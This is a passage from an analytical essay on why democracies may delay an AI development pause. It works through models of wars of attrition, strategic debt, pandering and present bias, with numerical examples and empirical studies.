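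A government could also slow AI in stages. It could start with the required wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed, and a later government could lengthen it. But it is much less clear than with tariffs that the first stage would bring a proportionate share of the benefit, since a short delay may give researchers too little time to solve anything important.

### When voters reward the party that acts

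So far, the policy has not affected a party's odds of winning. Furusawa and Lai also consider voters who reward the party that enacts it with a better chance of re-election in every later term. A party then has more to gain by acting, and if it waits, its rival may claim the reward instead.

Suppose the parties start with even odds, but a party that has enacted the policy wins 60% of the later elections it fights as the incumbent. Governments then act immediately if c is below 2.10, up from 1.67, and never act if c is above 3.26, up from 3. The delay at c = 2 therefore disappears. At c = 2.5, the chance that a government acts rises from 17% to 39%, which cuts the expected wait from five terms to about one and a half.

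Expensive policies need a much larger electoral reward. At c = 4, acting is worthwhile only if voters give the party that acted at least an 81% chance of winning each later election it fights from office. Few governments could count on that much gratitude for a single policy.

Rewarding action can even prolong the delay. In the 60–40 example, at c = 2.7, A acts because B never will. If voters offer either party an extra ten percentage points for acting, B becomes willing to act too, and A may wait for B to do so. If that becomes the pattern, the chance of action in any term falls from 60% to 40%.

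All of this assumes that voters see the long-term benefit and want the policy enacted early. In the 2011 version of their paper, Furusawa and Lai concede that some voters may be short-sighted and punish a government for the immediate cost, which may lengthen the delay.

### Delay without present bias

In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) explain why countries let large deficits and high inflation continue even when everyone agrees that taxes will have to rise. They argue that groups disagree about who should pay. In their model, the groups discount the future at a constant rate, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in and accept the larger share.

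They describe this as a war of attrition, a model that biologists developed for two animals fighting over a prize. Both suffer while the fight lasts, and it ends when one gives up. In the economic version, the government covers part of its deficit through inflation and other damaging taxes until one group concedes. Each group knows how much it suffers in the meantime but not how much the other does.

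Suppose the necessary taxes come to 1 a year, of which the group that concedes will pay 0.7 and the other 0.3. The interest rate is 5% and, for simplicity, the government isn't adding to its debt. Until one group concedes, each pays 0.5 a year through inflation, and inflation does one of them further damage of 0.6 a year. Holding out for another year costs the more damaged group 1.1, which is 0.4 more than the 0.7 it would pay if it conceded. But if its rival concedes first, it will pay 0.3 a year instead of 0.7 for ever, a saving worth 0.4/0.05 = 8. It therefore holds out as long as it sees more than a 5% chance that the rival will concede within the year.

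The group that suffers more concedes sooner. As time passes without a concession, each group learns that its rival must be fairly tough, and eventually one decides that waiting longer isn't worth it. Alesina and Drazen prove that agreement is immediate when the burden is split equally, and that a more unequal split lengthens the expected delay because there is more to win by holding out. Measures that make inflation easier to live with, such as linking wages to prices, also postpone agreement.

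The delay arises because the groups are in conflict and neither knows how much the other suffers. If everyone knew which group suffered more, that group would see that it was bound to lose and concede immediately. Martinelli and Escorza, in *When Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, extend the argument to groups that are known from the outset to differ in how much delay is likely to hurt them. They find that such differences shorten the expected delay, and that accurate shared information about the harm may remove it altogether.

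France after the First World War is Alesina and Drazen's main example. The right wanted indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, and the left wanted a levy on capital and a more progressive income tax. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister proposed raising everyone's income tax by 20%, and both Conservatives and Socialists opposed it. Eighteen months of inaction followed, while inflation rose and capital left the country. Raymond Poincaré finally stabilised the currency in 1926 with a plan that closely resembled his unsuccessful one of 1924. The history fits the theory well, but it is not an independent test because Alesina and Drazen built the theory with such episodes in mind.

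Britain faced a large deficit after the same war and dealt with it quickly. Alesina and Drazen attribute this to the dominance of the Conservatives, since in their account a dominant party acts because it can make its opponents pay. Furusawa and Lai's game also suggests that a dominant party would take on an expensive policy, but because it expects to be in office to enjoy the results.

Furusawa and Lai regard their middle range of costs as partly a war of attrition too, since each party hopes the other will bear the cost. But in their model, parties can delay even when they are identical and have no private information. Above the upper threshold, there is no war of attrition because neither party would ever give in. Sharing information about the costs or dividing the burden equally between social groups would therefore not end the delay.

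The two theories also treat the passage of time differently. In Furusawa and Lai's basic game, the fifth government to consider a policy faces the same cost and benefit as the first and is no more likely to act. In Alesina and Drazen's model, waiting wears one side down until it accepts a plan it once rejected. Gieczewski's *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (2023) adds public events that raise or lower the cost of fighting as the contest goes on. Each side gives in once conditions turn far enough against it, and until then, both fight on. If a legislature rejected an AI pause several times and then passed it soon after a serious accident, a war of attrition would explain the timing better than a fixed present bias.

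## How disagreement with a successor changes the choice

In Furusawa and Lai's game, both parties want the same policy, but each hopes the other will bear the burden of it. When rival parties want different policies, as they often do, an incumbent that expects to lose has to consider what its successor will do in office. Economists first studied this problem in public finance, where a government can borrow to limit what a successor with other priorities can do, a practice called strategic debt. Such disagreement can lead an incumbent to neglect the future, but it can also lead one to act before leaving office.

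### Borrowing when a rival will repay

Alesina and Tabellini (1990), in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt*, consider parties that disagree about what the government should buy. Pettersson Lidbom (2000), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, gives the example of a party that wants defence and a rival that wants welfare. If the defence party expects to lose, it borrows heavily, because its successor will repay the debt by cutting welfare.

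Suppose the government collects 100 in taxes each term, lenders charge no interest and nobody discounts the future. Each party values only its own kind of spending, and each further dollar adds less than the last, according to a logarithmic formula. A defence party that is sure to stay in power spends 100 now and 100 next term. One that wins re-election with probability p borrows

100 × (1 − p)/(1 + p).

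With even odds of re-election, the defence party borrows 33, so it spends 133 on defence now and leaves 67 for whoever governs next. The welfare party would borrow the same amount in its place. If each party valued its rival's spending half as much as its own, p in the formula would become 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and borrowing would fall to 14. That 0.75 is the β of the simple turnover model with α = 0.5, so this kind of strategic debt results from present bias.

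In *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, Persson and Svensson (1989) consider parties that disagree about total government spending. Suppose a conservative party would spend 80 next term and its rival 100, and every 10 of inherited debt makes either party spend 5 less. The conservatives dislike both spending that misses their target and the uneven taxes that come with borrowing. If their dissatisfaction equals the square of the spending gap plus a quarter of the square of the debt, they borrow 20 multiplied by their probability of losing. When they are certain to lose, they borrow 20 and their rival spends 90, halfway between the two parties' targets.

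A high-spending party that expects a conservative successor has the opposite incentive. It raises taxes and leaves a surplus, so that the conservatives find it easier to spend.

| Incumbent's chance of losing | Borrowing by either party when they disagree about what to buy | Borrowing by the low-spending party when they disagree about the total | Borrowing by the high-spending party when they disagree about the total |
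|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 14 | 5 | −5 |
| 50% | 33 | 10 | −10 |
| 75% | 60 | 15 | −15 |
| 100% | 100 | 20 | −20 |

The example leaves out one reason for the conservatives to borrow less. Taxes will have to rise once the high-spending party takes office, and a government that wanted to spread the burden evenly would start raising them now. Persson and Svensson show that when the conservatives are more "stubborn" than their successor, they borrow more than they would if they stayed in power. Pettersson Lidbom explains that a stubborn government cares more about getting the spending it wants than about the cost of uneven taxes.

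### A test in Swedish municipalities

Pettersson Lidbom tested the two theories on the debts of 277 Swedish municipalities from 1974 to 1994. All held elections every third year under the same rules, and most had a clear left-wing or right-wing majority. None of the four earlier studies he knew of had found systematic evidence of strategic debt. He thought the data might be the reason, since the United States has had few federal elections and rich countries' institutions differ too much for good comparisons.

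Nobody recorded what each council expected at the next election. Pettersson Lidbom first used the actual result as a substitute, but a council that lost might have expected to win. He then estimated each council's risk of defeat from how often power changed hands in its municipality. Power never changed hands in 117 municipalities and changed hands at least three times in 90.

By the second method, a right-wing council certain of defeat left 1,654 kronor (about 15%) more debt per resident than one certain of staying in power, while a left-wing council certain of defeat left 1,279 kronor (about 11%) less. These estimates allow for inherited debt and for local income, population and age structure. The results favour Persson and Svensson's theory, because Alesina and Tabellini's implies that both sides should borrow more when they expect to lose.

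The direction of these effects is better established than their size. Using estimated risks instead of actual results almost tripled the right-wing figure, from 577 kronor, but slightly reduced the left-wing one, from 1,375. Both should have grown if the first method's only fault were that it measured expectations badly. The second method also assumes that municipalities where power often changes hands have no other lasting reason to borrow more or less. Pettersson Lidbom tested for such differences and found none. He also reports a companion study that compared each municipality only with itself over time. It found that debt rose in election years by 12% under right-wing councils that went on to lose, but by only 1.5% under left-wing councils that went on to lose. Debt rose by 6–7% under councils that won again.

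Municipalities where power often changed hands did not build up debt faster than others. One would expect this if the two sides responded to the risk of defeat in opposite ways, and it is a reason to doubt that turnover always makes governments less careful about the future.

### Why polarised countries may invest too little

*Barriers to investment in polarized societies* (Azzimonti, 2009) applies Alesina and Tabellini's reasoning to economic growth. In the model, two groups agree on how large the government should be but want it to provide different things. The government raises money by taxing investment. An incumbent that may lose office taxes and spends more now, because its rival would spend any money left over on projects the incumbent's supporters don't value. Firms respond by investing less, so the country grows more slowly and ends up poorer.

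The more intensely the groups disagree, the greater the loss. An incumbency advantage reduces this loss, since a government that is likely to stay in power bears more of the consequences of its own taxes. A government that loses power may still have some reason for restraint if it expects to return and inherit the economy. But Azzimonti points out that with more stable governments, the group out of power goes longer without the public goods it wants.

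Azzimonti also compares democracies using data from the 1980s. Investment goods cost more relative to consumer goods in countries where survey answers about the role of government were more polarised, and less in countries with stable governments. Polarisation and stability together account for about 37% of the variation in this relative price. This is weak evidence of causation, because polarised countries differ from the rest in many ways. She mentions a rival explanation by Hsieh and Klenow, who think investment goods are relatively expensive in poor countries because those countries produce them less efficiently.

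An AI pause is also a kind of investment, but a successor cannot divert a lower risk of disaster to its own supporters as it can tax revenue. The growth that a pause gives up would have produced revenue for the successor to spend. An incumbent that expects to lose and dislikes its rival's spending plans has less reason to mind losing that revenue. Azzimonti's argument therefore gives little reason to expect polarisation alone to discourage a pause.

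### Why a cautious government might pause before it loses

Persson and Svensson's high-spending party saves because it expects its successor to spend too little. A government that takes AI risk seriously may have a similar reason to act early if it expects a permissive successor, one that would never pause AI development.

In the earlier example, a policy costs 60 now and brings 100 one term later, with δ = 0.8 and even odds at every election. If the incumbent gives public results 80% of their full weight when it is in opposition (α = 0.8), acting now is worth 12 to it. If it could count on whoever governs next to act, waiting would be worth 14.4, so it would wait. But if its rival is permissive, the policy happens next term only if the incumbent wins. Waiting is then worth 4.8, so the incumbent prefers to act now.

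The same switch occurs for any out-of-office weight between 0.5 and 0.875. Below 0.5, the incumbent won't act even if it is sure its rival never will, because it cares too little about benefits that may arrive while it is in opposition. Fear of a permissive successor therefore speeds up a pause only when the incumbent cares about AI risk for its own sake, not just about results it can enjoy in office.

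These figures also depend on the policy surviving a change of government. A successor could lift a pause, as President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. If a pause that ends early achieves nothing, the incumbent in the example should act only if the chance that a permissive successor would keep the pause is above 62.5%. The successor might keep it because repeal would be unpopular or would lack the votes in the legislature.

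A lower chance of re-election gives an incumbent more reason to act now, but also more reason to fear that its successor will undo the pause. If the incumbent wins only 20% of elections, waiting is worth 1.2 and acting now is worth 7.2, as long as the pause is permanent. If a successor could end it, acting now is justified only if the probability that the successor will keep it is at least about 86%.

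A short pause avoids much of this difficulty. Within a four-year term, a government could provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. Its successor could let development speed up again but could not undo what researchers had learned.

### Making it cheaper for a successor to act

A government can also make a pause easier for the next government. Harstad (2020) argues in *Technology and Time Inconsistency* that leaders who fear losing power may invest in green technology so that protecting the environment will be in later politicians' own interest. His *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters* (2015) gives a formula for how much more such leaders should invest than an investor who took later governments' decisions as given, and the difference is zero when discounting is consistent over time.

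Suppose the policy again has a cost of 60 and a benefit of 100, but now α = 0 and next term is the last chance to act. Every incumbent values acting at once at −20 but would like the next government to act. The next government would refuse too, but if research reduced the cost from 60 to 35, it would gain 5 by acting and would go ahead. Today's incumbent values that outcome at −0.4 × 35 + 0.32 × 100 = 18, so it would pay up to 18 for the research. An investor who assumed the next government would refuse regardless would see no use for the technology.

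Harstad reaches the opposite conclusion about investments that make later restraint less attractive. Drilling equipment makes it more expensive to cut back on fossil fuels, so a government that wants its successors to cut back should tax that equipment. He concedes that a tax on adaptation "may seem provocative", but recommends one because adaptation, such as growing crops suited to a warmer climate, makes later governments less eager to reduce emissions.

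For AI, the closest match to green technology would be the tools for slowing development that the employees' open letter called for. Data centres are more like drilling equipment, since a pause is more expensive when it leaves them idle. Defences against AI-assisted attacks would count as adaptation. Taxing those defences would be risky, because people would need them most if no government ordered a pause.

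Harstad also argues that subsidies should be larger the further a technology is from its final use. Basic research, for example, should get more than the installation of wind turbines because it influences a longer chain of later decisions. This holds when the discount rate falls gradually, as it does for a party with an incumbency advantage, but not under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, because today's government and the next then agree about every choice that comes after them.

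In Harstad's model, successors undervalue the policy only because they are present-biased. Harstad and Kessler remark that a similar logic applies when a green government fears a less environmentally friendly successor. But cheaper technology can lead a successor to adopt the policy only if the successor sees some benefit in it. A party that thinks an AI pause is worthless will refuse one that has any cost at all.

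### Climate policy when parties disagree

Behmer (2024), in *Essays on Economic Policy Design in the Presence of Political Constraints*, studies two parties that disagree about how much harm carbon emissions do. If the greener party could govern forever, it would use only a carbon tax. When it may lose office, it also subsidises clean energy, because a rival can cut the tax but has little reason to close a wind or solar farm that is already built. Construction and equipment make up roughly three-quarters of the cost of energy from such farms, so once built they can keep running cheaply and displacing fossil fuels.

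Using estimates from existing studies, Behmer calculates that the green party should subsidise clean investment by 9.5%, or 7.7% in a fuller simulation. With a carbon tax alone, clean investment would be about 34% lower than the party wanted. But in his main model, the party wants the same amount of clean investment whether or not it may lose office, and the risk of defeat changes only the policies it uses to achieve it.

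An AI pause is more like the carbon tax than the wind farm, because its effect on companies ends when a government lifts it. By Behmer's reasoning, a cautious government that expected to lose the next election might put more effort into safety research and less into a long pause.

Behmer also finds that the less green party may subsidise clean energy, at 60% of the green party's rate, because firms expecting better subsidies after the next green victory would otherwise delay their investments until then. Similarly, AI companies that expected a pause after the next election might rush to train their most advanced models first, which would bring some of the danger forward.

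Behmer treats election odds as fixed and lets parties set policy freely. Dodyk (2024), in *Inefficient Policies in the Green Transition*, adds a legislature in which most members represent areas that depend on polluting industries. They can block a carbon tax, so a green government begins with a low tax, or none, and pays firms to switch to cleaner equipment. It makes the subsidy just generous enough to win over the member whose vote it needs for a majority. Once enough firms have switched, most members represent areas that gain from a carbon tax. If the green government is still in office, it can then raise the tax to the level it prefers. If its rival has taken over, the new majority prevents the rival from lowering the tax.

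In this model, a greater risk of losing to a party that doesn't care about the climate can make the process easier to start. Firms that doubt a high carbon tax will come are less willing to switch, so fewer of them claim the subsidy. This leaves the government more money to share among all areas, which helps it gain support in the legislature. Dodyk finds that this effect prevails only if polluting areas are numerous enough at the start. The same risk also makes a later government more likely to stop the process halfway.

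A government that gives very great weight to emissions can also fail to get climate policy started, because polluting firms expect a harsh tax later and many claim the subsidy at once. The subsidy then costs too much for members from greener areas, who withdraw their support. Dodyk thinks the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, makes his account of polarisation plausible, but one law that fits the theory is a weak test of it.

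A long AI pause would be easier to sustain if it created industries with a stake in keeping it. Companies that test models for safety might defend the rules, but they would have to grow much larger to match the developers and investors who oppose them.

### Treaties and procedures that successors inherit

An international treaty may last longer than a domestic law because breaking it has costs abroad. Harstad and Kessler calculate how many countries would join a binding environmental agreement in which members take full account of the harm they do to one another. If governments discount consistently, no more than three join, since each country would rather stay out and benefit from the others' efforts. Present-biased governments, which also want to bind their successors, may join in larger numbers. The largest possible membership is

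2 + √[1 + (1 − β²)/h²],

where h is the harm that a country's pollution does to each other country, relative to the harm it does at home. With β = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the formula allows ten members.

If pollution does as much harm abroad as at home, h is 1 and the limit stays at three, however present-biased governments are. An AI disaster could threaten every country about equally, so by this formula the wish to bind successors would add no members to a strict treaty. Three might still be enough if only a few countries had companies that could build frontier models. Harstad and Kessler also show that a less demanding treaty with more members can leave every country better off. But they warn that very present-biased governments may break their promises, because the punishment comes later.

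Procedures also outlast the governments that create them, and a successor may use them for other purposes. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models this problem for governments' own use of AI in administration, rather than for a pause on AI development. In the model, an agency adopts AI to help decide cases because it is under pressure to save money. AI systems can make unpredictable mistakes, so the agency sets fixed criteria and keeps records that let others review the decisions. These rules make open abuses easier to catch. After an election, a new leader takes over the whole system and may have little respect for democracy.

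Such a leader can learn exactly what the review allows. Peterson imagines one who wants to use a regulatory agency against political opponents. In a traditional bureaucracy, he would have to persuade many officials to bend the rules, and some might refuse or talk to the press. With an AI-based review, his staff could revise their case against an opponent until it passed. So once the rules deter blatant violations, making them more uniform and easier to audit can increase the danger. A later democratic government may also struggle to dismantle the system, because so much of the agency's work depends on it.

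Peterson makes a formal argument but gives no evidence that any government has done this. A cautious government that wanted lasting controls on AI companies would face a related risk. If it created a power to block unsafe models, a successor could leave the power unused or use it to punish companies that had supported its opponents.

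## Why re-election can reward the popular choice over the better one

A party that cares about the country as much in opposition as in office may still refuse an AI pause that would lose it votes, because it wants to stay in office. Bonfiglioli and Gancia (2013) point out in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia* that in such cases the odds of re-election matter less than how much the incumbent can change them.

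A leader panders when she chooses a policy that voters favour despite having reason to believe another would serve them better. Kenneth Shotts, a political economist at Stanford, gives the example of Earl Warren (Snyder 2011). In 1950 Warren was seeking re-election as governor of California against an opponent who made an issue of Communist influence. Warren proposed that all state employees swear they were not Communists, seven months after he had denounced a similar oath for university teachers. Polls showed that the public wanted anti-Communist laws. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the oath violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably achieve little.

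### Evidence that voters will not see before the election

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, consider a leader who knows which of two policies is better for the public. Voters know only that the popular one is more likely to be right, and they are unsure whether the leader shares their interests or serves some other group. She wants to be remembered for doing what she thinks best, but she also enjoys holding office. Voters may or may not learn whether her decision was right before they choose between her and a challenger.

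Suppose a president receives secret test results showing that the next AI models will be dangerous enough to justify a pause. Suppose also that voters, who haven't seen the results, think there is a 70% chance that continued development is the better course. They think there is a 60% chance that the president wants what they would want if they knew the facts, and a 40% chance that she wants the opposite.

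If nothing can confirm the danger before the election, voters can judge a leader only by her decision. Suppose they expect any leader to act on her own preferences. If she lets development continue, their estimate of the chance that she shares their interests rises to 78%. If she orders a pause, it falls to 39%, because they think it more likely that she is serving somebody else than that the pause is right. A challenger has a 60% chance of sharing their interests, so voters re-elect the leader only if she lets development continue.

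Doing what she thinks best is worth 10 to the president. Re-election would give her 10 for the chance to do the same next term and 10 for holding office, which together are worth 16 to her now after applying a discount factor of 0.8. She therefore lets development continue, which gives her 16, rather than ordering the pause, which gives her 10. Nobody in this example is impatient, and voters would have wanted the pause if they had seen and believed the test results.

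A chance that the truth will come out changes her decision. If there is a 30% chance that voters will learn the facts before the election, pausing is worth 14.8 to her and continuing is worth 11.2. Write r for the value of re-election divided by the value of doing what she thinks best (here 1.6), and q for the chance that voters learn the truth in time. Maskin and Tirole show that leaders of every kind can keep making the popular choice only if

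r(1 − 2q) > 1,

which here means a q below about 19%. When rq is above 1, which here means a q above 62.5%, even leaders with other interests choose the right policy in their first term, for fear that voters will find them out. Between those values, leaders who share the public's interests follow their evidence, and the others sometimes imitate them.

The president's choice also depends on how much the decision matters to her. If she thought the danger so great that ordering the pause was worth 25 to her, she would order it and accept defeat. Maskin and Tirole give going to war as an example of a decision where the wish to leave a legacy may outweigh the wish for office. Their model, like Furusawa and Lai's game, therefore fits a moderately worried leader best.

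In the model, a leader who wins a second term does what she prefers, because she faces no further election. The president could therefore let development continue now and sincerely intend to pause it after the vote. If another election followed, she would face the same choice again. Her record would then look like that of a man who keeps putting off his tax return and never files it, although she had always thought the pause was right and delayed it because it could lose her the election.

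A challenger might campaign for the pause instead. *Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections* (2024) describes the usual objection that politicians find it hard to win with policies whose merits are obscure, and do better to promise what voters already believe is best. Maskin and Tirole's answer depends on how badly candidates want office. If candidates will promise anything to win and must keep their promises, pandering spreads to the second term. If they promise only what they believe in, voters can learn from a large field of candidates, because most candidates share the public's interests and the policy that more of them promise is probably the right one.

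Morelli and Van Weelden, in *Ideology and Information in Policymaking*, find that politicians pander more on divisive issues, because voters learn more from those choices about whose side a politician is on. Pandering can also affect what legislators tell each other. In the model of *Individual accountability, collective decision-making*, legislators discuss their private evidence before choosing a policy, and under some conditions they misrepresent it so that their colleagues will agree to the popular choice. Legislators considering a pause could therefore tell each other less about the danger than they know.

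### Whether an unelected body should decide

Maskin and Tirole ask whether voters, elected leaders or appointed officials should make such decisions. In their example, a referendum picks the right policy 70% of the time and an appointed official 60% of the time. An elected leader who panders does as well as the referendum in her first term and as well as the official in her second, so she is never the best choice over both terms. On a more technical question, where voters are right only 55% of the time, the appointed official does best.

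The official also has more reason than the president to find out the truth about AI. If learning it would change his decision 30% of the time, and each correct decision is worth 10 to him, he would pay up to 3 for the information. The president would pay nothing, because she will let development continue whatever the tests reveal. An opinion poll would be more useful to her. So a government that expects to pander has little reason to fund research into AI danger.

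Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials are most useful when voters know little, information is hard to acquire and results are slow to appear. All three conditions seem to hold for frontier AI. But Maskin and Tirole also conclude that elected leaders should take the most important decisions, partly because their choices help voters decide whom to remove. An AI pause is both technical and very important, so the theory does not settle who should order one.

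A less drastic remedy is to raise q. Maskin and Tirole suggest independent evaluation boards that report on elected officials' decisions, and argue that the evaluators should not face election, since they too might pander. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies could do something similar if they published their findings and voters believed them.

Some evidence shows that election changes how officials behave. Maskin and Tirole cite research by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, who found that households pay less for electricity in American states that elect their utility regulators. That fits the theory, but it is weak evidence of pandering, because low prices are popular and may also be what a fully informed public would choose.

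### When voters are judging competence

In 2001 Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model in which voters doubt the leader's ability rather than her loyalty. Abler leaders have better information, and voters try to judge a leader's ability from her decisions. Whether she panders depends on the quality of the challenger as well as on how soon voters learn the results.

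Suppose the popular policy is again right 70% of the time. An able leader always knows which policy is right, while a less able one receives evidence that is right 80% of the time. Voters initially think the incumbent is equally likely to be able or less able. If both kinds of leader follow their evidence, an able one makes the popular choice 70% of the time and a less able one 62% of the time. After a popular choice, voters therefore put the chance that the incumbent is able at 53%, compared with 44% after an unpopular one. If they also learn whether her choice was right, their estimate rises to 56% if it was and falls to zero if it was not.

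| Chance that the challenger is able, as voters see it | Popular choice, results unknown | Unpopular choice, results unknown | What helps the leader most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 44% | Wins | Wins | Being right |
| 44% to 53% | Wins | Loses | Often, being popular |
| 53% to 56% | Loses | Loses | Being right |

A leader who is well ahead can make an unpopular decision and still win, while one who is well behind can win only if events prove her right. In a close race, voters apply what Shotts and Scott Ashworth later called an asymmetric burden of proof. As Snyder reports their description, voters keep a leader who made the popular choice unless events prove her wrong, but keep one who made the unpopular choice only if events prove her right.

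An able leader in a close race gains by defying opinion only if voters have more than a 50% chance of learning the results in time. A less able leader whose evidence favours the unpopular policy has only a 63% chance of being right, so she gains only if the voters' chance of learning the results is above 79%. Below that, less able leaders start to make the popular choice against their evidence. Unpopular decisions then come mainly from able leaders, and voters who understand this begin to respect such decisions. An able leader may therefore win votes by defying opinion, but a less able one may be tempted to order an unpopular policy that she has reason to think wrong, because it makes her look well informed.

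In 2004 Canes-Wrone and Shotts examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. Presidents whose approval ratings were well above or well below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions, according to Newswise. This matches the pattern in the table, but it doesn't show that presidents with ratings closer to average pandered, because some may have agreed with the public.

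Journalists can reduce pandering by telling voters which decisions were right, but Ashworth and Shotts find that an honest press sometimes increases it. Commentators make mistakes, and a leader who fears being wrongly condemned for an unpopular decision may choose the popular one. If commentators criticise her only when the evidence against her is overwhelming, she may feel freer to do what she thinks is right. Experts disagree about an AI pause, so mistaken criticism of a leader's decision on one is a real risk.

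Gibbs and Shaver (2026), in *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation*, add that voters draw conclusions from when a leader acts. Voters who see no action can't tell whether the leader is preparing a sound policy or has none to offer. Once she acts, they can't tell whether a policy without results is slow or bad.

Suppose half of all leaders are able. In each half of a term, an able leader who doesn't yet have a sound policy has a 50% chance of developing one, which she adopts immediately. The policy then has a 50% chance of showing results in each half of the term that it is in force. A less able leader never has a sound policy, so she imitates able leaders who have no results by the end of the term. She adopts a bad policy early a quarter of the time, adopts one late a quarter of the time and otherwise does nothing. As a result, two-thirds of early policies are sound, but only half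 of late ones are.

If results almost never appeared before the election, the less able leader would adopt a bad policy three-quarters of the time instead of half. The benefits of an AI pause are similarly hard to see before an election, so the wish for re-election could lead leaders to adopt a badly designed pause or no pause at all.

### Neglecting work that voters cannot see

In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, too, an incumbent wants to look able, but here voters can't see what she does, only how well the country is doing. That depends on her ability, on luck and on how much she gives up now for later results. Neither she nor the voters know her ability at the start. By secretly neglecting long-term work, she can improve present conditions and hope that voters credit the improvement to her ability.

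Suppose voters expect an incumbent to sacrifice one point of present performance for future benefits, and that ability and luck together make performance vary with a standard deviation of two points. She has a 50% chance of re-election if she makes the sacrifice and a 69% chance if she secretly skips it. If re-election is worth 10 to her and the lost future benefits are worth 1.5, skipping the sacrifice gains her 1.9 (19 percentage points of 10) and loses her 1.5, so she skips it.

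Voters in the model are rational, so they come to expect the neglect and judge her by a standard one point higher, which returns her chance of re-election to 50%. She has given up something she values without gaining any votes. But if she resumed the work without their knowledge, she would appear one point less able, and her chance would fall to 31%. Bonfiglioli and Gancia describe such a leader as trapped, because voters expect short-sighted behaviour and would mistake anything better for incompetence.

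If performance varies twice as much, with a standard deviation of four points, neglecting the work raises her chance of re-election only from 50% to 60%. That gain is worth 1 to her, less than the 1.5 she would lose, so she does the work. Neglect does less to win votes when luck has a large effect on results, because a slightly better result is then weak evidence of ability. The same is true when politicians differ widely in ability, because one extra point will seldom decide whether she looks better than a challenger.

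The uncertainty that helps in Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model is about how far results reflect the leader's ability. It also has drawbacks, since leaders work less hard when results affect their chances of re-election less, and voters may find it harder to remove bad leaders. Uncertainty about whether a policy was right can instead encourage pandering, which becomes more attractive in Maskin and Tirole's model when voters are less likely to learn the truth before the election.

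Bonfiglioli and Gancia look for this effect in 20 rich countries between 1975 and 2000. Governments tended to reduce their deficits more after five years of unusually volatile output. The comparison controls for economic growth and very large deficits, but volatile periods often bring crises that force governments to cut spending anyway. It also measures only borrowing, which is one form of neglect. They cite better evidence that voters are not fooled. Adi Brender and Allan Drazen studied 74 countries and found that growth helped incumbents win re-election, but loose budgets hurt them.

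The model depends on voters not seeing what the government does. Voters would see an AI pause and could allow for its effect on growth, at least roughly. A government could more easily neglect preparation without being noticed, since few voters would know whether it had trained enough inspectors or paid for research on how to slow development safely. Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model therefore explains a failure to prepare for a pause better than a refusal to order one.

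### Voters who want to act later

The voters discussed so far have been patient. Bisin and colleagues consider voters who are present-biased and know it. The candidates in their model care only about winning, so their patience makes no difference.

Suppose each voter has $100 to spend over two years. Looking ahead, he wants to spend $50 in each. But he knows that with a β of 0.5 he will want to spend $67 in the first year once it arrives, so he locks $50 away until the second. Candidates then compete for his vote by offering a payment in the first year, which the government will borrow and later recover from him in tax. A payment of $17 gives him the $67 he now wants, so a candidate who refuses to offer it loses.

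Voters foresee this as well. If the law limits government borrowing to $20 a head, each voter locks away $70 and still spends $50 a year. But if the limit is $60, he spends $60 in the first year even if he locks away the whole $100. No voter can prevent the borrowing by saving differently, because one person's savings don't change what the majority will demand. If the taxes that repay the debt also damage the economy, that damage hurts everyone. Bisin and colleagues see this as an argument for constitutional balanced-budget rules.

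The same kind of competition could postpone an AI pause. If a pause, like the earlier policy, has a cost of 60 and a benefit of 100 one term later, voters with a δ of 0.8 and a β of 0.6 value a pause now at −60 + 0.6 × 80 = −12 and a pause next term at 0.6 × (−48 + 64) = 9.6. A candidate who promises to begin next term therefore beats one who would begin now. At the next election, voters again prefer to wait a term, and both candidates again have reason to promise a delay.

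Voters who recognise their own present bias may try to counteract it. Bisin and colleagues mention a model by Hwang and Mollerstrom in which present-biased voters may choose a patient person to decide what they vote on. The model also predicts gradual reform.

### Impatience, ignorance and distrust

Voters may oppose a pause now because they are impatient, because they doubt that it would work, or because they doubt that politicians would carry it through. Suppose three voters, each with a discount factor δ of 0.8, consider the same pause. The first has a present bias of 0.6. The second has no present bias but thinks there is only a 60% chance that a pause would make AI safer. The third is sure that a pause would work if governments kept to it, but thinks there is only a 60% chance that they would.

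| | Impatient voter | Voter who doubts the policy | Voter who distrusts politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a pause now | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Value of a pause next term | 9.6 | −9.6 | −9.6 |
| What could win support | A later starting date | Evidence that a pause would work | A commitment that is hard to reverse |

All three would vote against a pause today, so a government that wanted their votes would not order one. Only the impatient voter would support starting one next term. The other two would support a pause now if the chance they doubt rose above 75%.

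Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, used a survey experiment to find out why the public prefers early benefits. People gave less weight to policy benefits that would arrive later. Much of the difference came from uncertainty about whether policies would have their intended long-run effects and whether politicians would keep long-term commitments. Jacobs and Matthews found little sign of impatience.

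If the same is true of AI, information and trust matter more than voters' present bias, and Maskin and Tirole's model is a better guide than Bisin and colleagues' model. Voters may well be more uncertain about AI than about familiar policies, since even specialists disagree about the danger. But the experiment measured attitudes to policies in a survey, and people who answer patiently in a survey may react differently when a pause threatens their own jobs or savings.

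Distrust can also resemble impatience. A voter who fears that the next government will lift a pause may want it to start just after the election, when a government he trusts would have a full term to carry it out. He would give much the same answer about timing as a present-biased voter. But if a treaty stopped the next government from lifting the pause, he would support starting it today, while the present-biased voter would still want to wait.

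## Why voters may not reward prevention

Suppose a government risks its re-election by ordering an AI pause, and the pause prevents a disaster. By the next election, companies have lost money and no disaster has happened. Voters can see the losses, but they cannot tell whether there would have been a disaster without the pause.

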